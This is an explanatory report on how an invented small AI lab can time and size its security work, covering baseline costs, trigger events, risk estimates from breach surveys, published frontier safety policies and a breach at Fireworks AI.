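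| Few people with access to weights, with logs and alerts | ≈20 | Little extra | Moderate: others have to ask |
| Old checkpoints in encrypted cold storage | ≈10 | ≈$1,000 a year | Several hours to get one back |
| Approved browser extensions and apps only, plus an ad blocker | ≈5 | None | Moderate for people who try many tools |
| A delay on new software packages | ≈5 | None | Two or three days' wait, except for urgent fixes |
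| No working passwords or keys in laptop files | ≈25 | Little extra | Moderate: engineers change how they run programs |
| Malware detection that an outside service watches | ≈10 | ≈$6,000 a year | Low, with some false alarms |
| Separate backups | ≈10 | ≈$1,000 a year | Almost none |
| A named person in charge, a list of key assets and a one-page incident plan | ≈10 | None | Almost none |

The list includes an ad blocker because attackers sometimes use advertising networks to put malicious code on respectable websites. A lab that downloads other people's models should also choose file formats that can't run code when someone opens the file. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) thinks such formats rarely have significant downsides, so a small lab can use them too, even though the Centre wrote its advice on AI suppliers for governments and large organisations.

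Setting all this up would take the lab about 185 hours, or seven and a half hours per person. A team of five would need about 133 hours, or nearly 27 per person, because much of the work is the same at any size. Some very small teams might reasonably begin with the laptops, single sign-on, keys and backups, and do the rest over the following months.

If maintenance takes another two hours a week and an engineer's time is worth $150 an hour, a lab that stays at 25 people will spend about $62,000 in the first year. The invented lab will spend more because it is growing. Two hours for each of its 125 new hires, plus more subscriptions and keys, bring its total to about $147,000. It would spend some of that anyway, since every new hire needs a working laptop and accounts. By comparison, the security programme in the earlier calculation cost $0.6 million a year.

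With that calculation's 11% yearly risk of a breach and $9 million loss, the lab can expect to lose an average of $990,000 a year. The baseline would pay for itself if it removed about 15% of the risk in the growing lab, or about 6% in one that stays at 25 people. Nobody has measured how much it would remove, but these are small reductions to expect from measures that deal with stolen passwords, fake login pages and lost laptops. If the true risk were only 2%, the baseline would have to remove 82% of it to pay for itself in the growing lab, which is probably too much to expect, so it probably isn't worth its full price to a lab that almost nobody would attack.

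### Whether it slows research

Researchers may object that controls like these will slow them down, and DasSarma largely agreed. She said that the more threats a company tries to defend against, the less usable its systems become and the harder it is for people to work together and try things quickly.

This cost can easily exceed all the others. If the controls waste five minutes of each person's working day, a lab of 25 loses about 480 hours a year, worth roughly $72,000. That is more than the whole baseline costs a lab of that size in its first year, so a founder should worry more about small daily delays than about the price of the software.

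Much of the baseline causes little inconvenience. Single sign-on probably saves time, because people have fewer passwords to type and forget. Disk encryption and backups run in the background. Cold storage inconveniences people only when they unexpectedly need an old checkpoint, and most programmers won't notice that a package is three days old.

The objection is stronger where a control comes between researchers and the things they experiment on. A researcher who wants to examine the newest weights may have to wait for the one colleague who can grant access, who may be asleep. A lab can shorten the wait by letting two people approve requests and by making it easy to get one-day access that expires automatically. Some delay will remain, and if most of the 25 people work on the model itself, a strict limit would exclude people who need access. The rule about browser extensions and apps hinders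 work in a similar way, because useful tools appear every week in this field. Shonaldmann accepts that a company usually can't lock down the tools developers install, and probably wouldn't want to, which leaves a gap that the package delay only partly covers.

The baseline also stays tolerable because it leaves out the most disruptive measures. It doesn't compartmentalise research, so it does little to protect algorithmic insights, and it wouldn't stop a capable state. DasSarma described the kind of building where the US military develops secret software, with guards outside and no personal devices inside. Developers there need local copies of the documentation and software packages that other programmers look up online, and someone has to make sure the copies are safe. She thought work on some AI systems was heading in this direction, and called it "very, very inconvenient".

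## The case for letting what the lab holds set the date

A third group ties security to what a company has and who would want it. On this view, six people with an unreleased model worth millions need serious protection, while a company of 200 that builds on another firm's model and keeps no customer data may need very little. People who would wait and people who would start at once both tie security to a company's age instead.

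### What headcount rules miss

Some advisers use headcount to set the date instead. Michael Graham of Box, a file-storage company, recommends making the first full-time security hire at between 30 and 100 employees. The invented lab is adding about ten people a month, so it would reach 30 in two weeks and 100 in just over seven months, a window that covers more than half of its difficult year. Graham doesn't seem to think headcount alone should decide the date either, since the summary of his article, First Round Review's *How Early-Stage Startups Can Enlist The Right Amount of Security*, describes security as "continuously rebalancing risk as context shifts".

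Rami McCarthy admires Graham for daring to give a number, but thinks headcount is only loosely related to what a company needs. In *The First Security Hire Rule of Thumb* (2024), a post on ramimac.me, he makes the same complaint about rules that tie the hire to exceeding $1 million in yearly revenue, closing a particular funding round or passing a first security audit. Each rule is based on one factor among many, and he thinks counterexamples to any of them are easy to find.

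Security advice based on headcount would be much the same for two AI companies, Arcee and Magic, even though they differ in what they have to protect. Arcee had 30 people and less than $50 million in total funding, and it gives its largest model away. Magic, which builds models that write software, had between 11 and 50 employees in late 2024 and had raised $465 million, according to its profile on Wellfound, a job site for startups. Magic also says that its safeguards depend on keeping control of its models.

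McCarthy's rule is to hire "when security is an unavoidable distraction from scaling your business". By then, engineers are already doing some security work, and a founder or CTO is losing significant time to it. The signs include long security questionnaires from customers, audits, engineers facing questions they can't answer, and regular interruptions from attacks or newly discovered flaws. He warns against waiting until the company is overwhelmed, because hiring is slow and the undone work piles up.

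This is better than a headcount, but it measures how much security bothers the founders, which may have little to do with how much there is to steal. A lab that is quietly training its first model has no customers to send questionnaires, and if it doesn't monitor its systems, it won't notice attacks either. Its founders could hold something very valuable for a long time without security ever distracting them. McCarthy says his advice best fits companies that sell software over the internet, and that he is less confident about businesses further from that type.

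Iomergent's *Startups & Early-Stage Companies* gives much higher figures, saying that most startups make their first full-time security hire at 300 to 500 people, or at $75 million to $200 million in yearly revenue. At its present pace, the invented lab wouldn't reach 300 people for more than two years. Iomergent says startups should first engage a fractional CISO, an experienced head of security who works for a company a few days a month. It sells this service, so it may keep a customer for longer if the startup puts off a permanent hire.

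The same page lists signs that a company needs security leadership now, including customer data without clear controls, a lost sale, a worried investor, a refused insurance application and a recent near miss. The list also suits the seller, but a lab can use these events to set a date without hiring Iomergent.

### How a trigger works

A trigger is an event, named in advance, that starts a defined piece of work. The founders write down the event, the work, who will do it and when it must be finished. They make these decisions before the rush to launch, so they don't have to argue about them again during it.

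The event that sets the date should be something that plainly has or hasn't happened. "A customer has sent us a file" is a better trigger than "we hold sensitive data" because people can disagree about what counts as sensitive. The event should also come before the danger if possible. A break-in is a poor trigger because the lab has already suffered the loss, and a lost sale is only a little better.

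Triggers address one weakness in the case for waiting. A lab may learn very little about its true risk by waiting a year, but it can always check whether it has accepted a customer's files or spent $1 million on a training run.

The table gives possible triggers for the invented lab. The times are estimates, and the lab should finish each piece of work before the event if it can.

| Event | At the invented lab | Work it starts | Time needed |
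|---|---|---|---|
| First training run above $1 million | Happened: the present model cost $15 million | Restrict and log access to weights and training code; encrypt old checkpoints | ≈1 week |
| First customer data | Happened: two pilot customers | Separate storage for each customer, a deletion date, a short list of people who can open the files | ≈3 weeks |
| First method the lab decides to keep secret | Probably happened, but nobody wrote it down | Share the details only with teams that need them | ≈1 week |
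| First unreleased model that beats every free one at something customers pay for | Unknown: nobody has compared them | An outside test of the defences, fewer machines that can hold the weights, limits on large transfers | ≈3 months |
| First outside access to the model | Planned for month four | Separate the public service from the training systems; put someone on call | ≈6 weeks |
| First model that might give real help with cyberattacks or weapons | Not expected this year | Defences at RAND's SL3, under an experienced head of security | ≈12 months or more |

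The customer-data trigger could have more than one level. Holloway's *Minimum Viable Security*, part of a book for startups, notes that customers expect more from even a very young company if it handles health records, financial information or commercial secrets. It adds that a company planning to grow fast will probably sell to larger and more demanding customers. A lab whose pilots involve hospital records should therefore do more on security than a lab whose pilots involve published manuals.

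At least two of the six events have already happened, so for this lab the third view gives the same starting date as the second, which is now. The two views differ on what to secure first. Someone who wants every company to start early would begin with laptops and logins, while someone who goes by triggers would begin with the weights and the customers' files, and add laptops and logins because they give access to both.

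The two views differ more about a lab with 25 people, no customer data and no model of its own. None of the events in the table has happened there, and the full baseline probably isn't worth the cost for such a lab.

A trigger doesn't determine when to hire. To decide that, the lab can add up the weekly hours that the triggered work will keep requiring after setup. If the total is more than about half of one person's week, the lab should probably start looking for someone to hire, because the work is taking an engineer away from work on the model. This is close to McCarthy's rule, except that the lab can estimate the hours before they become a distraction.

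### Capability triggers in published policies

Larger AI companies already use triggers, mostly based on what their models can do. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous capabilities in AI systems, compared twelve companies' policies as they stood in December 2025. Nine of the policies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and eleven included measures to protect model weights.

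Google DeepMind's framework was among the clearest in tying security to what a model can do. It recommended RAND's second security level for a model that could add severe harm by helping people with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It recommended the third level for a model that had sped up AI development well beyond its historical rate. It recommended the fourth for a model that could replace any team of Google's AI researchers at similar cost, but said the whole field would have to adopt that level.

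Magic's policy is more relevant to a small lab. The company promised to adopt security measures based on RAND's report on model weights "if and when we observe evidence that our models are proficient" at cyberattacks, automating AI research, copying and sustaining themselves, or helping with biological weapons. A model would show proficiency at cyberattacks if, for example, it cut an expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws to a tenth or less. Magic would then restrict access to its weights, code and training systems, and make theft extremely difficult for criminals and eventually for states.

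METR still listed Magic's policy among the twelve in December 2025. The listing doesn't show whether Magic was following the policy or whether any of its models had come near a threshold.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Magic got 8% for its treatment of risks, against a median of 21% and a best score of 41%, and 10% for governance, against a median of 20%. The paper gave Magic some credit for describing cyber threats in measurable terms. But the company's security targets had no numbers and no clear connection to the thresholds, and its own engineers would report whether a model had passed the benchmark scores that act as triggers.

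Some of the criteria are a lot to ask of a company with a few dozen people, which is unlikely to have a risk committee, an internal audit department and a full-time risk executive. The scores also involve judgement and are based on what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. Being small isn't much of an excuse for the missing targets, though, because a small company can write down a number as easily as a large one. Nor did being larger guarantee a better score, since xAI got only 5% for risk treatment.

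A small lab has another reason not to copy Magic's trigger unchanged. These policies aim to prevent catastrophes, so their thresholds depend on how much harm a model could do to the public. A competitor may want a model long before the model could help anyone attack a power grid. The invented lab's model could be worth $15 million to a thief and still fall below every threshold on Magic's list. Magic may well guard its models for commercial reasons too, and its promise covers only the extra measures. A lab that relied on such a promise alone would leave a valuable model exposed until it became dangerous enough to cross a threshold.

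Some companies avoid this gap by having protection that applies whether or not a model has a dangerous capability. Microsoft's policy required robust baseline security for any model advanced enough to need an assessment, and more if the assessment found a high risk. Cohere described a set of core controls for the whole company. A small lab can do the equivalent by putting the cheapest parts of the baseline in place whatever its models can do, and using triggers for the rest.

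### When the trigger comes too late

Even a trigger that fires on time can leave too little time for the work. In 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), a collection of podcast extracts, Holden Karnofsky said that much of the work is getting companies to do things everyone already knows they should do. He thought these things were hard in practice and took many attempts to get right, and that demand for security people far exceeded supply. Karnofsky writes about how to reduce the risks of advanced AI and said he was no security expert, but McCarthy, who talks to companies that are trying to hire, also warns that hiring can be slow.

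Leaving aside the customers' data, suppose the invented lab has not yet trained its model and needs 90 days to put the $0.6 million programme in place. If it waits for a test of the finished model before starting, the weights will be unprotected for 90 days. If it starts when training starts, and training takes 33 days, as VentureBeat reported for Trinity Large, the weights will still be unprotected for 57 days.

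The earlier figures were an 11% yearly risk, a $9 million loss and a programme that removes three quarters of the risk. With these, 90 days of protection are worth 0.11 × 0.75 × $9 million × 90/365, or about $183,000. To have that protection ready on the day training ends, the lab must pay for the programme for an extra 90 days, which costs about $148,000. Starting earlier is therefore worth about $35,000, provided the model turns out to be worth stealing.

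Many models don't succeed. If the lab starts early and the training run fails, it has spent the $148,000 for nothing. On these figures, starting early pays off only if the founders see at least an 81% chance of success, so a generous margin isn't obviously right for expensive work. It is right if the model might help someone build a weapon, because the $9 million leaves out the harm to people outside the lab. It is also right for cheap work, such as limiting who can open the weights, which the lab can do before any training run.

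Several larger companies build in a safety margin. OpenAI's policy required extra safeguards during development for models that "have reached or are forecasted to reach" its highest capability level. Google DeepMind planned early-warning tests, with the alert score set low enough to catch a model that might cross a threshold before the next round of testing. Stelling and colleagues also recommend margins, because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly.

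METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are well behind the best, so it suits small labs better. The developer starts with cheap benchmark tests and estimates how much more computing power its models would need to pass a set of deliberately low scores. If a model passes any of them, the developer tests it more thoroughly for dangerous capabilities. For some of these capabilities, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, the developer must have the required security in place before it develops a model that has them.

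The template's example scores are relative to the best models of early 2024, and a competent new model would probably pass many of them today. Outdated scores like these err on the safe side because they trigger added protection too soon. But if every model passes them, a lab can't use them to tell which model needs more protection, so someone has to keep them current.

A small lab can use gates for ordinary events as well. It can refuse to accept a customer's first file until the separate storage exists, or to start the training run until it has restricted access to the output folder. This will sometimes delay a launch, but based on the times in the table, the gate on customer data would add three weeks at most, and less if the lab started the work while still negotiating the contract.

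### Who decides that it has happened

The people who decide whether a trigger has fired often have reasons to hope it hasn't. At a small lab, the founders would have to pay for the security work, and the engineers who run the tests may be the same people who want to release the model. Even if they are honest, they can test a little less thoroughly or decide that a borderline result doesn't count. A promise to act on observed evidence is especially weak here, because a company can avoid finding that evidence by doing little testing.

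Stelling and colleagues found that the larger companies' policies leave plenty of room for this. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. Seven of the twelve didn't mention internal audit, and none promised to let outside testers publish their findings without interference. Companies had also weakened some commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why. An outsider would therefore struggle to tell whether a company had ignored a trigger, though the findings don't show that any did.

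Triggers based on what a lab holds can be worded more precisely than triggers based on what a model can do. Two engineers might disagree about whether a model is proficient at cyberattacks, but they are unlikely to disagree about whether the lab has spent $1 million on computing. Meta's older policy set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the company could have argued that an attacker had other ways to cause one. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* lowers the bar to whether a model would "substantially contribute", but "substantially" still leaves a lot to judgement.

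Another reply is to require caution when the evidence is unclear. Under METR's template, a developer that has reached the stage of thorough testing must treat a model as having a dangerous capability unless there is reasonably strong evidence that it doesn't. If the developer can't confirm within four weeks of starting its tests that its security matches the model's capabilities, it stops developing more capable models until it can. Weak testing then leads to more precautions, so the engineers have a reason to test properly.

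Under the template, an independent auditor also reviews the scores and forecasts every three to six months, and an outside organisation checks once a year that the company is following its own policy. Employees can report violations anonymously. All this would be a lot of work for a lab of 25 people, and an auditor whom the lab pays and can replace may not be very independent.

A small lab can get less expensive outside checks from its customers and investors. A pilot customer can write the storage requirement into the contract and ask for proof before sending anything. An investor on the board can receive one page every three months that lists each trigger, whether it has fired and how the founders know. Neither needs to understand machine learning to check most of the events in the table, because those events leave behind an invoice, a contract or an account. For triggers that depend on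 what a model can do, the lab would need someone with technical knowledge and no stake in the launch.

No list of triggers will include everything. A lab that adds ten people a month will see many small changes that nobody holds a meeting about, such as a fifth engineer copying the weights to a test server. Headcount is useful here because the number of accounts and laptops does grow with the staff. The invented lab could check who can open the weights and the customers' files when it reaches 40 people, and again at 80 and 120.

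## How a small lab can judge its exposure

A lab's exposure depends on more than what it holds, but a founder without security training can roughly estimate it in a day, with help from the engineer who runs the cluster and whoever runs operations. The numbers will be poor but usually good enough to decide what to protect first.

### A method for one day

1. List what the lab holds, where every copy is, and who can open it.
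2. For each item, write down who would want it and what it would be worth to them.
3. List the ways in.
4. Estimate the chance of losing each item in the next twelve months, as a range.
5. Estimate the loss to the lab and, separately, the loss to others.
6. Multiply the chance by the total loss, and rank the items by the result.

The first step probably takes longest, because people make copies and forget them. The weights may be on a test server, and a customer's file may be in somebody's downloads folder. The list should include rented computing power and the money in the bank, which a thief can use without knowing anything about AI.

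An item may be worth much less to a thief than it cost the lab. Someone who steals a model that cost $15 million can't openly advertise it, and buyers won't pay much for it if a free model does the same job.

RAND's attacker grades are useful here because they include budgets. In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which pools records from almost a hundred organisations, the median ransom was about $140,000, and 69% of ransomware victims paid nothing. A victim is therefore worth something like $43,000 to a gang on average, or more if a few victims pay very large sums. That would justify an OC2 attack, which costs up to $10,000, but not an OC3 attack at anything near $1 million. This reasoning doesn't apply to states, which want things other than money and may already have the tools.

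RAND lists 44 attack vectors, which is too many to review in one day. A founder can start with the five that experts considered feasible even for an amateur: exposed credentials, wrong settings, former employees, tampered open-source software, and tricking the staff. Verizon's figures suggest three more to check. Outside firms were involved in 55% of breaches at small and medium-sized businesses, and 26% of those breaches began with a software flaw. Employees also send company data, most often source code, to AI services their employer hasn't approved.

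Before seeing anyone else's estimate, each person should write down the lowest and highest chance of a loss that wouldn't surprise them. Otherwise everybody tends to drift towards the founder's guess. The group can then agree on a range and use its midpoint.

### Breach rates by company size

Published breach rates are the obvious place to look for that range. The British government's science and technology department, DSIT, asks businesses every year whether they have noticed a breach or attack in the past twelve months. These are the results from DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026):

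| Size of business | Noticed a breach or attack | Victim of a cyber crime |
|---|---|---|
| Micro (1 to 9 staff) | 42% | 17% |
| Small (10 to 49) | 46% | 24% |
| Medium (50 to 249) | 65% | 41% |
| Large (250 or more) | 69% | 48% |

The invented lab will move from the second row to the third within a year. But the first column includes attacks that failed, and most of what businesses reported was phishing (fraudulent emails and websites). Only 1% of businesses reported that outsiders had got into their files or networks, and 3% were victims of a cyber crime other than phishing. The median cost of a business's most disruptive incident was £0.

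Larger companies have more people to trick, but they may also be better at noticing attacks. DSIT suggests that smaller firms report fewer attacks partly because they monitor less. Its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* adds that the whole survey may underestimate breaches, since organisations can report only what they have detected.

Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) covers more serious events. The research firm modelled public records of over 150,000 incidents and estimated that a typical organisation has a 9.3% chance of at least one incident in a year, up from 2.5% in 2008. Organisations with less than $10 million in yearly revenue had 0.60 times the median chance, and those with more than $100 billion had 3.46 times. This puts the chance for the smallest firms very roughly at 5% or 6%.

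That figure could be too high or too low. Cyentia estimated it from organisations already in its incident database, which leaves out firms with no known incident and pushes the estimate up. The database also contains only incidents that became public, which pushes the estimate down. Verizon's report doesn't settle the question, because it counts 7,152 confirmed breaches at small and medium-sized businesses without giving the number of businesses they came from.

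These figures fit AI labs badly. Cyentia sorts firms by revenue, so a lab with two pilot customers and a $15 million model falls in the same tier as a corner shop. The closest category in the UK survey, information and communication, has a rate of 63%, but that comes from only 81 businesses, few of which are likely to train models. A private company usually has no duty to disclose the theft of its own model, so such thefts rarely reach any database. Verizon's data ends in November 2025 and DSIT's interviews ended that December, so neither reflects what attackers can do with this year's AI tools.

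A founder can still use the figures for ordinary crime. In DSIT's survey, 1% of businesses reported ransomware and 3% reported fraud resulting from a breach or attack. There is no base rate for the theft of model weights, so the founder has to estimate a range using judgement.

Records of past losses weaken the case for heavy security spending at a small lab. Among firms with less than $100 million in revenue, Cyentia found a median loss of $357,000 and a 95th percentile of $9.1 million. Only about one loss in twenty was therefore as large as the $9 million that the invented lab has so far assumed for a breach. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) also found few large insurance claims. Of 8,936 claims from firms with less than $2 billion in revenue, only 66 reached $5 million.

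An expected loss depends on the average, which a few enormous losses pull far above the median. Cyentia gives no average for small firms. If their losses follow a lognormal curve, a common lopsided shape for such data, the average is about $2.5 million. (The same method gives $11 million for firms of all sizes, and Cyentia's actual figure is $14 million, so the shape seems about right.)

With an average loss of $2.5 million and the 11% risk used so far, the lab can expect to lose about $275,000 a year. The $147,000 baseline would have to remove more than half of the risk to pay for itself, and the $0.6 million programme couldn't pay for itself even if it removed all of it. The case for the programme therefore depends on losses that these records mostly leave out. Cyentia's figures cover direct costs such as lawsuits and repairs, but not the harm to a lab when a rival catches up by copying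 its model.

### The invented lab's list

The lab should therefore estimate the risk of model theft separately from the risk of ordinary crime. The figures below are guesses that three people could make in an afternoon.

| What the lab holds | Who would want it, and its worth to them | Likeliest ways in | Chance in a year | Loss to the lab | Loss to others | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
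| Weights of the unreleased model | A competitor, ≈$3 million | Stolen login; departing employee | 1–9% | $9 million | Little | $450,000 |
| Customers' files | An extortionist, ≈$50,000 | Stolen login; supplier; wrong sharing setting | 1–9% | $2 million | $4 million | $300,000 |
| Training code and methods | A competitor with its own chips, ≈$1 million | Departing employee; stolen login; unapproved AI tools | 2–18% | $2 million | Little | $200,000 |
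| Working systems and backups | A ransomware gang, ≈$43,000 | Unpatched flaw; infected attachment | 1–5% | $2 million | Little | $60,000 |
| Rented computing power | An opportunist, ≈$50,000 | Leaked key | 2–18% | $350,000 | None | $35,000 |
| Money in the bank | A fraudster, up to $250,000 | Fake invoice | 2–6% | $250,000 | None | $10,000 |

The ranges for ransomware and fraud start from DSIT's rates and go higher, because this lab is growing fast and new staff don't yet know which requests are normal. The estimated loss from fraud is far above what most British businesses reported, because a fake invoice imitating the lab's monthly computing bill could be very large.

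The founders think a thief is more likely to get the code than the weights. Ladish gave Filan two reasons to expect this: source code takes up much less space, and far more people need access to it.

Customers' files rank second only because the table includes the customers' own losses. If the founders counted only the lab's losses, the files would be worth $100,000 a year and rank below the code. A founder who leaves out other people's losses will therefore protect the code before the files, which is the wrong order from the customers' point of view.

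After the ranking, it helps to review how an attacker could get in. A stolen login or a leaked key could lead to the weights, the customers' files, the code or the computing account, which together make up 93% of the expected loss. Security keys and single sign-on help protect all four, so they come before any measure that protects only one.

### When a guess is wrong by a factor of ten

Some of these guesses could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The next table changes one item at a time. An error has the same effect whether it is in the chance or the loss.

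| What the lab holds | Rank as guessed | Rank if the expected loss is a tenth of that | Rank if it is ten times that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the unreleased model | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Customers' files | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Training code and methods | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Working systems and backups | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Rented computing power | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Money in the bank | 6 | 6 | 4 |

Any of four of the six items could rank first if a single guess is wrong, so the exact order isn't very reliable. The founders can be fairly confident that the bank account isn't their biggest problem. They can also cheaply rule out some of the bad cases. A spending limit on the computing account stops a $350,000 loss from becoming a $3.5 million one, and a tested backup limits ransomware losses in much the same way.

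The guess about the weights matters most because it determines whether the lab should buy the $0.6 million programme. If the guess is right, the lab's own expected losses come to $855,000 a year, and a programme that removed three quarters of them would save $641,000, slightly more than it costs. If the risk to the weights is only a tenth of the guess, the programme would save $338,000 and the lab shouldn't buy it. The baseline is a much safer purchase because it would cover its cost by removing 17% of the losses in the first case and 33% in the second.

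So the founders should try to improve their guess about the weights first. The quickest way is to spend a few days comparing the lab's model with the free ones, which nobody at the lab has done. If a free model is just as good, hardly anyone has a reason to steal the lab's.

### Where a small lab can stop

For each item on the list, the lab has to decide which attackers to defend against. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let each organisation judge whether a given level of protection is worth the cost. They also accept different levels for different assets, such as level four for weights and level two for insights if the weights are in more danger.

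The invented lab could reasonably aim for the second level for its weights, code and customers' files, and the first level for everything else. That should stop most attackers up to OC2. It could prepare for the third level if the model turns out to be valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think an ordinary company can reach that level, but it involves formal rules for classifying data, a programme against insider threats, separated networks and checks on suppliers. A team of 25 would struggle to run all of these.

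The fourth and fifth levels are out of reach for a small lab. They can require isolated buildings that block stray electronic signals, government-style vetting, and limits on where researchers may travel, and some of the measures may be impossible without a government's help. A small lab should assume that a capable state determined to get something from it will succeed. For now, it should assume the same of a well-funded criminal group or a trusted employee.

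This is a good reason to decline to hold some things:

- Another company's unreleased weights. A lab that tests other developers' models can run its tests on the developer's machines.
- Files that a state would want, or that would do great harm if they leaked, such as government records or medical histories with names attached. The lab can ask for a version without the names, or work inside the customer's own systems.
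- A model that might give real help with weapons. The lab shouldn't train one until it has the defences to keep it.

Refusing to hold customers' files may lose a sale, but the lab can often hold them for less time instead. If a pilot needs the files for three months and the lab then deletes every copy, the lab holds them for only a quarter of the year. Other things being equal, that cuts the expected loss from $300,000 to $75,000, a bigger reduction than most security products would achieve for the price.

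The lab has to hold its own model, so it can only accept that a strong attacker might steal it, and make sure the company could survive the theft.

### Two common mistakes

Founders who say their company is too small to be a target are nearly right about attackers who choose their victims carefully, provided the lab has nothing rare. A team of 25 with no model of its own and no customer data can probably ignore spies. In Cyentia's data, a larger firm is also more likely to have an incident than a smaller one.

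The claim is wrong about attackers who don't choose their targets. Many attacks on small firms are opportunistic, according to the Cyber Readiness Institute's *2026 Verizon Cyber Report* (2026), a summary for small businesses. The victim's industry and revenue matter less than whether one of its passwords has been stolen or its software has an unpatched flaw. A program that scans the internet for leaked keys will find the invented lab's keys as easily as a bank's. The claim is also wrong about a lab with few staff and a valuable model, because thieves want a valuable model regardless of how many people made it.

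Criminals also attack technology companies, though some founders think only a state would bother to attack an AI lab. Verizon found a financial motive in 84% of confirmed breaches in the information sector and espionage in 16%. At small and medium-sized businesses, the motive was financial in every case, although the true share of espionage is surely above zero, since spies try not to leave a record. Ladish mentioned Lapsus$, a criminal group far less capable than most states, which stole company secrets from Nvidia and source code from Microsoft.

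The claim is closer to the truth for training methods, because few thieves other than states and large competitors have the chips to use them.

This mistake can be the more harmful of the two, because it gives founders who can't keep out a state an excuse not to try to keep out anyone. But even states have limited resources. Ladish estimated in 2024 that a previously unknown flaw in the Chrome browser might cost $1 million to develop, and every use risks discovery, after which Google fixes it. A state will therefore prefer to use a leaked password if one is available. Ordinary precautions won't defeat a determined state, but they may make a small lab not worth the effort of attacking.

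### Why a quiet year is weak evidence

A company that has seen no sign of a breach for a year may have good defences, but it may also have failed to spot an intruder, or nobody may have tried yet. The quiet year is therefore weak evidence that the founders' estimates were too gloomy. Ladish calls the problem of knowing whether security is working "security epistemology". While he worked on Anthropic's security team, he put controls in place and couldn't tell whether they worked. An engineer who keeps a service running, by contrast, gets constant feedback, because people complain as soon as it stops.

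Some victims go years without noticing a break-in. Ladish compared leaked documents showing whom the US National Security Agency had hacked with what was public at the time, and many of the victims apparently hadn't known.

Founders can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a year without a detected breach should lower their estimate that one occurred. Suppose a lab had a 20% chance of a breach last year and a 20% chance of noticing one if it happened. Out of 100 such labs, 20 would have a breach, and 16 of those wouldn't notice it. The other 80 would have no breach. So 96 labs would notice nothing, and 16 of them would have had a breach. Founders who noticed nothing should therefore lower their estimate only from 20% to about 17%.

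If each lab had an 80% chance of noticing, 16 of the 20 would know about their breach and only four wouldn't. There would be 84 quiet labs, of which four had a breach, or about 5%. In general, if *p* is the chance of a breach and *d* is the chance of noticing it, the chance that a quiet lab has had one is

*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*).

The 20% and 80% are illustrations, because nobody seems to have measured how often small labs notice a breach. The true figure must vary greatly with the kind of attack. A ransomware gang demands payment, so a year without a demand is excellent evidence that there was no ransomware attack. Someone who copies the weights with a stolen login may leave no sign except a log entry that nobody reads. A year with no sign of a breach is therefore most informative about the fourth item on the lab's list and least informative about the top three.

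A quiet year is even weaker evidence about next year. As the earlier calculation showed, it would barely change the invented lab's estimate of its yearly risk even if the lab were sure to notice any breach. If the lab would notice only one breach in five, a quiet year lowers the chance that the risk is 20% rather than 2% from 50% to 49%. It would take about 60 quiet years for that chance to fall to 10%. This assumes that attackers' interest stays the same, which is unlikely once the lab launches a product and people have heard of it.

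The lab can improve its chance of noticing a theft much faster than it can accumulate years without a known incident. It can plant a decoy key that opens nothing and sends an alert if anyone tries it. It can also hold drills in which one founder asks an engineer to download a large file from the weights folder at night, tells nobody else, and waits to see whether anyone asks about it. After five or six drills, the founders will have a rough idea of whether their chance of noticing that kind of theft is closer to 20% or 80%.

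### What an outside test adds

A lab can also get feedback by paying a professional to attack it. In an outside test, often called a penetration test, the professional spends a week or two trying to get in and then explains how it went. This imitates an OC2 attack fairly closely. A short test for a company of 25 people might cost about $30,000.

Suppose the founders think there is a 50% chance that their defences have a hole that such an attacker could use, and that a good tester would find an existing hole 80% of the time. If the tester finds nothing, the chance of a hole falls to about 17% by Bayes' rule. If the tester gets in, the lab learns which hole to fix. The lab can therefore learn more about its defences from two weeks of testing than from years without a detected attack.

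The test can also show whether anyone notices an intruder, so only one founder should know the dates. If the tester spends a week in the lab's systems and no one reacts, the founders should not assume they would notice a real thief.

A test doesn't show how many people want to attack the lab, so it improves only part of the estimate. A tester hired to check only the website won't discover that a former employee can still open the weights folder. An OC2 test also doesn't show whether the lab could stop stronger attackers, and testers rarely try to bribe anyone.

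Founders might instead use a security rating, a score that some firms calculate for thousands of companies. Insurers widely use these scores to set prices, so a good one may help the lab get cheaper insurance. But *Cyberattacks and Firm Size* (2025), from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, points out that the ratings come from models rather than direct observation. A good score therefore doesn't mean that anyone has tested the lab's defenses.

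Test results also go out of date quickly at a lab that adds ten people a month. The invented lab plans to give outsiders access to its model in month four, so a test in month three would leave a few weeks to fix what the tester finds. The lab should probably pay for another test before the end of the year, because by then it will have several times as many accounts to attack.

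## What attacks on small AI companies show

The invented lab's figures are mostly guesses, so it helps to compare them with attacks on real companies. Few of the known victims are strictly small labs. Most host models, supply tools or run other people's code, and some have more than 200 staff. The comparison is still useful because small labs rely on the same kinds of credentials and cloud machines, and often buy from companies like these.

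### Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI runs open models for other businesses and helps them train their own versions. It is four years old, with 304 employees and $1.8 billion in funding, according to a company profile by Bordeaux (2026). It is too big to count as a small lab, but the invented lab could become something like it in a few years.

On October 6, 2026, Fireworks found that someone was using its internal credentials. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, reconstructed the breach from the companies' own statements. Some customers had stored keys and tokens for other services in the settings of their evaluation jobs, and the intruder could read them. Fireworks said at first that it had no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets. On November 9, after an outside investigation, it said the intruder had also accessed billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, datasets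 and incomplete model weights. Fireworks has not explained how the intruder got the credentials.

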